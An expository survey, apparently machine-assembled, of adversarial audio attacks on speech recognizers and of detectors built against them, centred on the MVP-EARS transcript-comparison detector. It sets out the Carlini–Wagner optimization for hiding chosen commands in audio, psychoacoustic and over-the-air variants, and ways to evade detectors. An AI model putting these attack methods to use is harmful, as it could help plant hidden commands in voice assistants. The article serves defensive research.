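# Detecting adversarial audio through model disagreement, uncertainty and learned classifiers

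## Adversarial audio and what a detector has to do

Adversarial audio is speech or other sound altered slightly so that a speech recognizer transcribes it as words an attacker chose. A speech recognizer, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, is a program that turns recorded speech into text. A person who plays the altered recording hears the original sentence, perhaps with faint noise, while the recognizer may return a command to unlock a door or make a bank transfer. Voice assistants, live captions and meeting transcripts depend on recognizers, and *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) showed that false text from a recognizer passes into the assistants and note-taking tools that use its transcripts. A detector is a program that runs alongside the recognizer and flags recordings that appear to have been altered in this way.

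### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The recognizer first cuts this list into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, as Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems. In the classic design, a fixed formula then reduces each frame to a small set of features. A Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame holds at each frequency, and further steps rescale the result to match human hearing, which responds unevenly to pitch and loudness. Some newer recognizers instead learn their own features from the raw waveform.

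A neural network takes the features and produces, for each frame, a probability distribution over tokens, which may be letters or pieces of words. If the tokens are letters, the output is a table of probabilities with one row per character and one column per frame. A decoder turns this table into text. The simplest decoder picks the most probable letter in each frame. Beam search, which is more common, tracks several candidate strings and returns the most probable phrase.

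Many recognizers learn this mapping through connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that needs only recordings and their transcripts, not the timing of each letter. CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet and converts a frame-by-frame string to text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks, so that a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all frame-by-frame strings that convert to the correct transcript, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss.

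DeepSpeech, a recurrent network with an open-source version from Mozilla, works this way. So does the newer wav2vec 2.0, which first learns to predict hidden parts of unlabeled audio (self-supervised pretraining) and is then trained to transcribe. OpenAI's Whisper instead uses an encoder-decoder design and writes its text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A third group of systems passes the encoded speech to a large language model, which writes the transcript. These differences matter for security because, as Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) note in *Hearing the Unspoken*, a weakness in one generation of recognizers may not exist in the next. However, nearly all current recognizers compute a probability distribution over tokens at each step, and several detectors use it.

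### The Carlini–Wagner attack and its successors

In training, the audio stays fixed and the weights change. An attacker can swap the two, holding the weights fixed and changing the audio until the loss for some other text becomes small. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this on DeepSpeech for arbitrary phrases, and much of the later work on attacks and detectors starts from their method. Write x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation (the sound that the attacker adds) and t for the chosen text. The attack then solves this problem:

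minimize ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The first term penalizes a large perturbation. The second, ℓ, is the CTC loss for the chosen text, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the first term. The constraint limits loudness by letting the perturbation's peak level in decibels exceed the recording's by at most τ, which is negative once the limit is tight. The search begins with a loose limit. The attacker backpropagates the loss through the network and the feature formula to every audio sample, and an optimizer adjusts the samples for up to 5,000 rounds. When it finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers τ and resumes, until the optimizer finds no solution.

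Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of crowdsourced speech, and gave each clip ten wrong target phrases. Every attack produced an exact match with its target. The perturbation was on average 31 dB quieter than the recording, which puts its highest peak at about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Each example took about an hour to generate on a single graphics card. The same method used a louder perturbation to make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and a quieter one to make it return nothing for spoken sentences.

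These first examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Random noise too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording also removed the target text. Carlini and Wagner could build examples that withstood such noise, but the perturbation grew by about 10 dB. Sensitivity to noise matters for detection because a normal and an attacked recording can yield equally fluent text but respond very differently to a small disturbance.

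Peak loudness is also a poor measure of what people hear, so psychoacoustic attacks use a model of hearing to keep the perturbation at each frequency quiet enough that louder sounds nearby in the recording drown it out. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) takes its hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. Its attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, and listeners in the study could not make out the hidden text. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage attack. The first stage searches for a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, and the second penalizes every part of the perturbation's spectrum that rises above the hearing threshold.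 The attack succeeded for all full-sentence targets against Lingvo, a Google recognizer.

Attacks played over the air have been harder to hide from listeners. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, combined the CTC loss with a hearing-threshold penalty and simulated more than 700 rooms during the search. When played from a portable speaker to a laptop, the best version produced exactly the target text in 40% of attempts, but people could still hear it as noise. Liu and colleagues play a separate noise of about one second before the speech instead of hiding the sound under it. The noise resembles a notification tone or a car horn, and the same noise works whatever the speaker says next. Across 13 open-source recognizers, the attack produced the attacker's text in 93.4% of digital trials and 89.5% of over-the-air trials. A detector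 that performs well on faint perturbations may not detect this kind of attack.

### What the attacker wants and knows

All the attacks above can be targeted, meaning that they make the recognizer output a text the attacker chose. An untargeted attack only makes the output wrong. Carlini and Wagner dismiss most untargeted attacks on speech as uninteresting, since an attacker gains little when "sentence" comes out as "sentense". This is a fair objection for voice commands, but less so for captions or minutes, where garbled text is itself the damage. Xie and colleagues, for instance, raised a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6% with perturbations computed while the speaker was still talking. (The word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct text.) Most detection research concerns targeted attacks.

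Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as Carlini and Wagner could. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs and must work by trial and error. In early work, white-box attacks were much more powerful. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, used both methods to produce adversarial clips against DeepSpeech. White-box clips took 18 minutes on average to produce, while black-box clips took 90, could hide no more than two words, and differed more from the original audio.

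An attacker without access to the recognizer can also build an adversarial example on a proxy model, another recognizer whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not built on. Attacks that only cause errors transfer more easily than attacks that produce an output the attacker chose. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), audio made on a small Whisper model also caused errors in other Whisper models and in wav2vec 2.0. Abdullah and colleagues, however, found that optimized attacks on the recognizers of their day almost never transferred.

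The attacker may also know about the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defense is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Against a detector, the natural adaptive attack is a joint one, which seeks both the attacker's chosen transcript and a "normal" verdict. Catching attacks designed without knowledge of the detector is a very weak test, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls necessary but not sufficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. These defenses come from machine learning generally rather than audio in particular, but the argument does not depend on the kind of input.

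### Detectors and what follows a flag

Detectors for adversarial audio fall into three families. A comparison detector runs the same recording through the recognizer it protects (the target recognizer) and one or more auxiliary recognizers, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much; Zeng and colleagues built one. An uncertainty detector measures the uncertainty in the target recognizer's own output. In *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020) do this by transcribing the recording many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) compute how widely the recognizer spreads its probability over tokens. A learned classifier is a separate model trained on normal and attacked recordings to tell new ones apart. The families overlap because detectors of the first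 two kinds often pass their measurements to a small trained classifier, which makes the final decision.

None of these methods recovers the words the person spoke, so the system around the detector needs a rule for flagged recordings. It can refuse to act, which stops the attack but also turns away legitimate users whose recordings the detector flagged by mistake. Alternatively, it can ask for confirmation, as assistants have long done for some commands. Siri, for example, read a dictated message back before sending it. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) points out that an attacker who can play one command can also play a "yes" before the owner reacts. Confirmation on a screen or with a button would avoid this weakness, though many smart speakers have no screen.

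### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each recording a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by an operator. The detection rate is the share of attacked recordings that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal recordings that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Pizarro and colleagues describe a common procedure, which is to choose the threshold using only normal recordings so that few false positives occur. This procedure doesn't require examples of the attack in advance.

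To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random attacked recording gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Suppose one detector scores 99% of attacks above every normal recording and the remaining 1% below them all, while another scores every attack above 99% of normal recordings but below the last 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but the first catches 99% of attacks with no false alarms, while the second catches none until its operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%. For this reason, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend looking at the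 curve only up to the false positive rates that a system could tolerate in use.

How much it could tolerate depends on how rare attacks are. Take 1,000,000 recordings, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Recordings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Normal recordings | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

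Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99 are real, or about 1%. The detector is wrong about only one normal recording in a hundred, but there are nearly ten thousand normal recordings for every attack. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson made this point about network intrusion detection in 2000, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field had not absorbed it two decades later.

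A better detection rate would hardly help here, since catching all 100 attacks adds one true alarm to the 99. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. At 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and 9% of alarms are real. At 0.01%, about half are real. The original detector would also reach about half if attacks were a hundred times as common. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common attacks on deployed recognizers are, so the 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and the true figure may well be lower.

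Published tests rarely come near these conditions. Zeng and colleagues used 2,400 normal and 2,400 attacked clips, a large collection for the field at the time. One false alarm among 2,400 normal clips is a rate of 0.04%, which in the example above would mean about 417 false alarms against 99 true ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged recordings. If it asks for confirmation, even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would add only one extra question per hundred commands, and many people would accept that for a command that moves money. If it refuses flagged commands outright or sends every alarm to a human analyst, the same detector is close to useless.

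## How MVP-EARS compares the transcripts of several recognizers

Zeng and colleagues built the comparison detector MVP-EARS around DeepSpeech and named it after multiversion programming, a method of writing reliable software that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and all the versions run side by side. At set points, another program compares their results and picks one, for instance the result that most versions returned. Engineers have used the method in flight-control software for airliners. It also helps against attackers, because an input that exploits a flaw in one version usually doesn't affect the others, so the outputs differ.

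Zeng and colleagues treat speech recognizers as versions of a single program. Google, Amazon and Mozilla have each written software to the same broad specification, turning speech into text, and an adversarial recording is analogous to an exploit. MVP-EARS raises an alarm when the recognizers disagree, but it does not take a vote on what the speaker said.

MVP-EARS also inherits a known weakness of multiversion programming, which assumes that teams working separately make independent mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption and found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Speech recognizers may be even less independent, since many are trained on the same public speech collections and some start from the same pretrained network.

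### A precedent in image recognition

Earlier in 2018, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues tried a similar idea on pictures in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*. They passed each picture through two networks they had trained separately for the same task. For handwritten digits, they paired a convolutional network with a simpler fully connected one, and for small color photographs, VGG16 with ResNet50, two well-known convolutional designs. Each network returns ten probabilities, one per class. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples, uses all twenty probabilities to decide whether the picture is normal.

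The attacks in this study were untargeted. For each picture, the researchers chose one of the two networks at random, computed the attack from its gradients, and increased the distortion only until that network made a mistake. The SVM distinguished normal from attacked pictures with 91 to 93% accuracy on four gradient-based attacks. When they trained it on one of these attacks and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 78 to 93%. A detector trained only on blurred digits did much worse, at 54 to 66%, where guessing would give about 50%.

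Monteiro and colleagues argued that the two models should have substantially different structures, so that an attack computed from one network's gradients affects the other differently. Zeng and colleagues accept this principle but object to comparing probabilities. They argue that an attacker can gradually adjust an image until the two networks return similar probabilities, whereas a detector that compares only finished transcripts forces the attacker to make the transcripts agree. But comparing text adds little protection of its own, because the transcripts will also agree if the attacker can make a second recognizer write the chosen command. The protection comes almost entirely from the difficulty of fooling both recognizers.

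### From transcripts to scores

MVP-EARS sends a recording to the target recognizer and all the auxiliary recognizers at the same time. In the experiments the target was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, because the published Carlini–Wagner attack works on that version. The auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a recording in which a person says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker's text is "a sight for sore eyes":

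| Transcript | Returned by |
|---|---|
| "I wish you wouldn't" | Google and Amazon |
| "I wish you live" | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 |
| "A sight for sore eyes" | DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the target |

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 gets the end of the sentence wrong, but its transcript is still far from the attacker's text.

To measure how much the transcripts differ, MVP-EARS first applies phonetic encoding, which replaces each word with a code for its pronunciation. This keeps different words that sound alike from lowering the score as much as they would if spellings were compared directly. MVP-EARS then computes the Jaro–Winkler similarity between the target's encoded transcript and each auxiliary's. Statisticians developed this measure to match names in records that may contain spelling mistakes, and it runs from 0 for strings with nothing in common to 1 for identical strings.

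For two strings a and b, let m be the number of matching characters. Two characters match if they are the same and lie close enough together: their positions may differ by at most half the length of the longer string, rounded down, minus one. Let t be half the number of matching characters that come in a different order in the two strings. If m is zero, the Jaro similarity J is zero. Otherwise

J = (m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m) / 3

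where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. Winkler's addition rewards strings that begin alike. With ℓ as the number of identical characters at the start, up to a maximum of four, and the usual constant of 0.1, the final score is

JW = J + 0.1 · ℓ · (1 − J)

For "pear" and "pair", the positions of matching letters may differ by at most one, so p, a and r match. They come in the same order, which gives m = 3 and t = 0. J is then (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/3)/3, or about 0.83. The common prefix is one letter long, so ℓ = 1 and the score rises to 0.85. In their conference talk, Zeng and colleagues used these two words to show the effect of phonetic encoding, which gives both the same code and raises the score to 1.

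Unrelated words can score well above 0. "Wish" and "sight" score 0.63 because both have i as their second letter and h as their fourth. A useful threshold is therefore fairly high. For detectors with one auxiliary recognizer, Zeng and colleagues set it between 0.82 and 0.88 in the experiment that used only normal recordings for training.

With three auxiliary recognizers, each recording yields three scores, and a trained classifier decides whether the three scores together look normal. Zeng and colleagues mainly used an SVM, but a nearest-neighbor classifier and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did almost as well.

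The MVP-EARS paper also compares six similarity measures, three with phonetic encoding and three without. The choice mattered most when the auxiliary recognizers were Google's and Amazon's. With the Jaccard index, which measures how many elements two texts share, the detector wrongly flagged 38 of 480 normal recordings. Adding phonetic encoding cut this to 3, and Jaro–Winkler with phonetic encoding produced no false alarms in that test. The better methods otherwise differed by only a few recordings out of 960, too few to establish that Jaro–Winkler is the best choice in general.

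### Accuracy against attacks on one recognizer

The 2,400 normal recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Of the 2,400 adversarial ones, 1,800 came from the white-box method of Carlini and Wagner, who supplied 990 of them, and 600 from a black-box method. Every adversarial recording fooled the target. Zeng and colleagues divided the data into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. With an SVM, the average results were as follows:

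| Auxiliary recognizers | Accuracy | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google, Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

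Adding recognizers reduced false alarms even though each recognizer makes its own mistakes, presumably because one odd score need not trigger an alarm when the others are normal. The gains are small in absolute terms. The detector with all three auxiliaries made about six errors in 4,800 recordings, one of them a false alarm, while the weakest pair made about twelve. One false alarm is also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher than the observed 0.04%.

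DeepSpeech 0.1.1 worked surprisingly well as an auxiliary, exposing nearly all the attacks even though it has the same architecture as the target, with some changes to the implementation. Structural difference was hardly needed here, although Monteiro and colleagues thought it essential. The attacks fitted one version of one recognizer so closely that almost any other version or recognizer could expose them, provided it transcribed normal speech well.

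When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi as the auxiliary, detection accuracy fell below 80%, because the version they ran made many mistakes on normal recordings and so disagreed with the target even without an attack. Differences in format can also cause disagreement on normal recordings. In a smaller 2018 study of 1,125 normal and 1,125 attacked recordings, Zeng and colleagues traced one false alarm to DeepSpeech writing "SEVENTEEN SEVENTEEN" where Google wrote "1717". Converting all numbers to words before the comparison would remove this kind of error.

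The detector also worked on attack methods that were not in its training data. Zeng and colleagues set thresholds for detectors with one auxiliary using only normal recordings, allowing a false positive rate of up to 5%, and these detectors caught at least 99.83% of all 2,400 attacks. Detectors with several auxiliaries caught at least 99.17% of black-box attacks when trained only on white-box attacks, and at least 99.89% of white-box attacks when trained on black-box ones. As the design would suggest, the classifier cannot learn to depend on the acoustic quirks of one attack method, because it never receives the audio.

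Zeng and colleagues also tested the detector on untargeted inputs, made by adding loud noise to 118 clear recordings of American speakers from Common Voice. The noise had about four times the power of the speech. People could still understand the sentences, but the recognizers' word error rates rose above 80%. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the detector flagged more than 90% of these recordings, whichever auxiliary it used.

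This is a crude test of untargeted attacks, since nobody optimized the noise to fool a recognizer. It is more useful as evidence about false alarms, because a person who gives a command beside a running machine produces much the same kind of recording, and the detector would probably flag that too. The normal recordings in the main test came from the clean part of LibriSpeech, so the false positive rates in the table apply to clear reading in good conditions. The rates would almost certainly be higher in a kitchen or a car, or for speakers whose accents the recognizers handle unequally well. False alarms need not be a serious fault in a voice assistant, which should perhaps confirm any command that two recognizers transcribe differently. But they do make an alarm from MVP-EARS weak evidence of an attack.

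### Attempts to make attacks transfer

All these results depend on attacks that fool only the target recognizer. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to make recordings that would fool two recognizers, and failed in three experiments.

Zeng and colleagues began with CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands for Kaldi in music. Its inventors had described extending it to DeepSpeech by taking a song that already makes Kaldi write the command and running the Carlini–Wagner attack on it with the same command as the target text. When Zeng and colleagues tried this, the resulting recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Next they chained the white-box attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the black-box attack on version 0.1.1, but no recording fooled both versions. Finally, they changed only the Kaldi setting that controls how it subsamples the frames of a recording. CommanderSong's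 recordings did not fool the altered copy, although the attack's inventors had never claimed that they would.

These failures show how fragile the attacks of the time were, but they are not a strong test of what an attacker could do. Both attempts to fool two recognizers ran one attack after the other. The second attack was not constrained to preserve the effect of the first, and its changes to the audio could easily destroy it. A more natural approach, available to any attacker who has the weights of both recognizers, is to search for one perturbation that lowers both losses at once.

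Other evidence from the period is mixed on whether attacks transfer between recognizers. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer Transformer recognizer. But *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes adversarial song clips that were made on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the version MVP-EARS protected in its tests, and also worked on Microsoft's speech service for five target phrases. A detector with Microsoft's recognizer as its only auxiliary would have missed these clips because the two transcripts would have matched.

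### Training on attacks that did not exist

Zeng and colleagues expected that someone would eventually produce transferable attacks, and wanted to prepare the detector in advance. They had no recordings of such attacks to train on, but the classifier uses only similarity scores, so they could invent the scores that a transferable attack would produce.

Zeng and colleagues created "hypothetical" adversarial examples that fool the target and one or two of the three auxiliary recognizers. Each example is a vector of three scores, one for each auxiliary's agreement with the target, and has no actual audio. If an attack fools the target and Google's recognizer but not DeepSpeech 0.1.1 or Amazon, the target and Google both write the attacker's command, so they should agree about as well as they do on normal speech. For this case, the researchers drew Google's score at random from those of the 2,400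 normal recordings. They drew the scores for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon from those of the 2,400 real attacks, where agreement was poor. They produced 2,400 vectors for each of six cases. In three cases the attack fools one auxiliary, and in the other three it fools two, leaving one that still disagrees with the target.

When the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same case, its accuracy was between 96.46% and 99.25%. The more telling experiment trained it on one case and tested it on another. The following table gives the share of invented attacks that it caught when only one auxiliary still disagreed with the target:

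| Examples used in training | Only Amazon disagrees | Only Google disagrees | Only DeepSpeech 0.1.1 disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks, on which all three disagree | 36.79% | 30.33% | 65.17% |
| Only Amazon disagrees | – | 76.17% | 74.38% |
| Only Google disagrees | 23.13% | – | 72.12% |
| Only DeepSpeech 0.1.1 disagrees | 10.08% | 16.04% | – |

The top row describes the ordinary detector, which has 99.88% accuracy. It caught 99.83% of invented attacks that fooled one auxiliary, because the other two still disagreed. It missed most attacks that fooled two, unless the remaining auxiliary was DeepSpeech 0.1.1. In practice, then, the ordinary detector needs two of its three auxiliaries to resist the attack. In the bottom row, the classifier was trained only on attacks in which DeepSpeech 0.1.1 disagrees, so it relies on that one score and largely ignores disagreement from Amazon or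 Google.

Zeng and colleagues then trained what they call a comprehensive system on all three cases in which a single auxiliary disagrees. It was 97.22% accurate on new vectors of the same kinds, and it detected every real attack and every invented attack that fooled only one auxiliary. However, its false positive rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% for the ordinary detector, because a detector that reacts whenever any one recognizer disagrees also reacts when one makes a bad mistake on normal speech. In the earlier example of a million recordings, that would mean about 34,700 false alarms instead of about 400.

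An experiment on invented scores can show whether a classifier can separate one pattern of agreement from another, and how many false alarms result, but not how often a real attack would produce such a pattern. Real attacks may also transfer only partly. An auxiliary recognizer might transcribe half of the command, or get one word wrong, and its score would then fall between the high and low values from which Zeng and colleagues drew. Some of the adversarial clips in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* did yield fragments such as "to my home" and "the new version". The random draws also combine scores from unrelated recordings, whereas in real audio a mumbled or noisy sentence tends to lower all the scores together.

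None of the six cases covers an attack that fools every auxiliary. By the logic of the method, such an attack would produce the same scores as a normal recording, so no amount of training could separate the two. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that at least one recognizer must remain unfooled, but they thought it difficult, if not impossible, for attackers to fool them all in the foreseeable future. That forecast was reasonable in 2019, but later attacks on recognizers with shared pretraining have made it much less reliable.

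### Similar sentences and the cost of extra recognizers

An attacker can also avoid the transfer problem by choosing speech that already resembles the command. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MVP-EARS will probably fail in this case, because the transcripts are similar even though only the target has been fooled. For example, an owner might say "close the front door" while the target transcribes this as "open the front door". Without phonetic encoding, the Jaro–Winkler score for these two sentences is 0.91, above all three thresholds that Zeng and colleagues set for single auxiliaries. The score is high because 17 characters match in the same order, even though the meaning is reversed.

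They answer that the detector still takes away most of the attacker's freedom, since earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording. This is true, and the restriction hinders an attacker who has to use whatever the victim happens to say or play. It is less of an obstacle for someone who records the carrier sentence and can write it to suit the command. The measure is also most lenient on long dictated messages, where the stakes may be highest. A changed amount or a missing "not" barely moves a score computed over the whole text, and Winkler's bonus for a shared beginning raises the score further when the change comes near the end. A detector that compared the actions the transcripts would trigger, rather than their characters, would handle such cases better, but it would need information about what the assistant does with each command.

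The delay MVP-EARS adds depends on where the auxiliary recognizers run. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds per recording on the researchers' machine. Running version 0.1.1 in parallel added 0.065 seconds, or 0.74%, though it roughly doubled the computing. The comparison and classification took a few millionths of a second. Amazon's online service took so long to return transcripts that Zeng and colleagues considered it unsuitable for immediate use, and they recommended running good recognizers locally. Running them locally would also avoid sending a household's speech to a second company.

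### Choosing auxiliaries among newer recognizers

Someone building such a detector today could choose better recognizers than DeepSpeech. Pairing a CTC recognizer such as wav2vec 2.0 with an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper seems attractive, because the two turn sound into text in different ways. Xie and colleagues point out that Whisper can use the surrounding words to override a stretch of corrupted sound. They study attacks in which a trained network generates the perturbation, and they leave open whether any such attack can transfer from CTC recognizers to encoder-decoder models like Whisper. But they also observed that Whisper occasionally invents words on short clips of normal speech. Voice commands are short, so using Whisper as an auxiliary recognizer could cause false alarms where the detector is most useful.

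Attacks that only cause errors, such as the one in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, transfer between recognizers more easily than targeted attacks, but that does not necessarily help them evade a detector that compares transcripts. Two recognizers that both transcribe a sentence incorrectly will often make different mistakes, and the detector responds to the difference. To avoid detection, the attack would have to cause similar mistakes in both, which is closer to what a targeted attack must do.

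Later detectors make the same kind of comparison with different models. One defense for voice assistants uses a single additional recognizer to keep the computing load low. For images, researchers have compared a deep network with much simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, assuming that a perturbation made for one will affect the other differently. Another image detector trains small networks to imitate a large one and treats poor imitation as a sign of attack. It trains only on normal pictures, so it needs no examples of attacks. When the attacker knew the detector's weights and targeted it as well, the detector remained robust on two of the four image collections tested.

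## Why targeted attacks failed to transfer between older recognizers

A detector that compares transcripts depends on an auxiliary recognizer outputting different text when an attack makes the target recognizer output the attacker's text. Zeng and colleagues supported this assumption with failed attempts to make attacks transfer, and other researchers soon tested it on a much larger scale.

### Copies of one recognizer

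The largest test is in an appendix to the survey by Abdullah and colleagues, who chose conditions that favored the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech with the same data, architecture and settings, until each had a word error rate of about 8%. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. An attacker who builds an attack on one copy therefore knows everything about the other eight except their seeds.

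The researchers took 98 test clips that every copy transcribed correctly and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to turn them into 11 phrases, including "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They kept 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with faint perturbations and others with louder ones that made the recognizer more confident. None produced its phrase on another copy, and the phrase was never among the other copies' ten most probable transcripts. No attack transferred when the researchers repeated the test with the same seed.

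They then tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit and continues after the attack succeeds, raising the recognizer's confidence in the attacker's text. In image recognition, such high-confidence examples tend to transfer better. PGD produced about 240,000 more recordings, and none of those transferred either.

These counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because the 17,243 recordings cover only 1,078 combinations of 98 clips and 11 phrases, with an average of 16 versions of each combination. Still, about a thousand distinct attempts without a success is a strong result. It suggests that even a second copy of DeepSpeech, trained in the same way, could have served MVP-EARS as an auxiliary recognizer against the attacks of the time.

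Targeted attacks could transfer when the target differed little from the correct transcript. For each clip, Abdullah and colleagues also used the recognizer's second-ranked transcript as the target. If the correct transcript is "Mary had a little lamb", the second-ranked one might be "Mary belittled a lamb". These attacks transferred in 6.5% of cases with faint perturbations and 40% with loud ones. For the third-ranked transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

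In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found something similar with five small recognizers of a newer design. Their attack only had to add the word "But" before the correct transcript, and it transferred in 18% of cases on average. Such attacks are of little use for issuing commands, but they show that transfer becomes harder as the target text differs more from what the person said.

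Targeted attacks also failed to transfer between recognizers other than DeepSpeech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested recognizers built on Transformers and on LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's text, so a perfect attack would score 0%. Examples made on a Transformer had an error rate of 96% on an LSTM recognizer, which means that its transcripts contained almost none of the attacker's words. The rate was still 86% between two recognizers that shared an encoder but turned its output into text differently.

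An attack can fail to transfer even between two copies of the same network trained from the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics cards used for training, which do not always perform their calculations in exactly the same order. The resulting small differences can grow until the copies draw different boundaries between transcripts. To be sure of transfer, an attacker would have to predict this randomness. However, this cannot be the whole explanation, because image classifiers are trained on the same kind of hardware and attacks on them often transfer.

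### Taking a small recognizer apart

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the recognizer itself, using an ablation study to remove or change one component at a time and measure the effect. Their first attempt, on DeepSpeech, revealed little because the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. The rate was also 0% for wav2letter, a large recognizer without a recurrent network.

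They therefore built a recognizer simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 weights and recognized spoken digits from one to nine in one-second clips. Otherwise it followed the classic design, using mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as fixed features and a recurrent network to assign a character to each frame. They trained five copies with identical settings and seeds, and made 4,050 adversarial clips. Each clip fooled the copy it was made on with more than 99% confidence, and the attack had no hard limit on loudness.

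On average, 42% of these attacks transferred to another copy. The researchers ran a comparable test on image classifiers of about the same size, which recognized handwritten digits, and there every attack transferred. To explain the gap, they changed one part of the speech recognizer at a time and trained five new copies after each change:

| Change to the small recognizer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
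| None | 42% |
| Images as input instead of audio | 19% |
| Learned features instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |

The output type had the largest effect on transfer of the three components the researchers replaced. A recognizer that labels every frame gives an attack many chances to fail. If the attacker wants "cat" and the second recognizer labels the first few frames as h, the result is "hat". A classifier that gives one answer for the whole clip has no frame labels to get wrong, and attacks on it transferred almost as reliably as attacks on images.

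Recurrent networks may hinder transfer for a related reason. A recurrent network carries a memory of earlier frames forward, so a change to one frame also affects how it processes later ones. Small differences between two copies can accumulate over the clip. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measures only the effect of removing the recurrent network. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues expected the more complex recurrent networks in real recognizers to hinder transfer further, since they have more weights, but did not test this.

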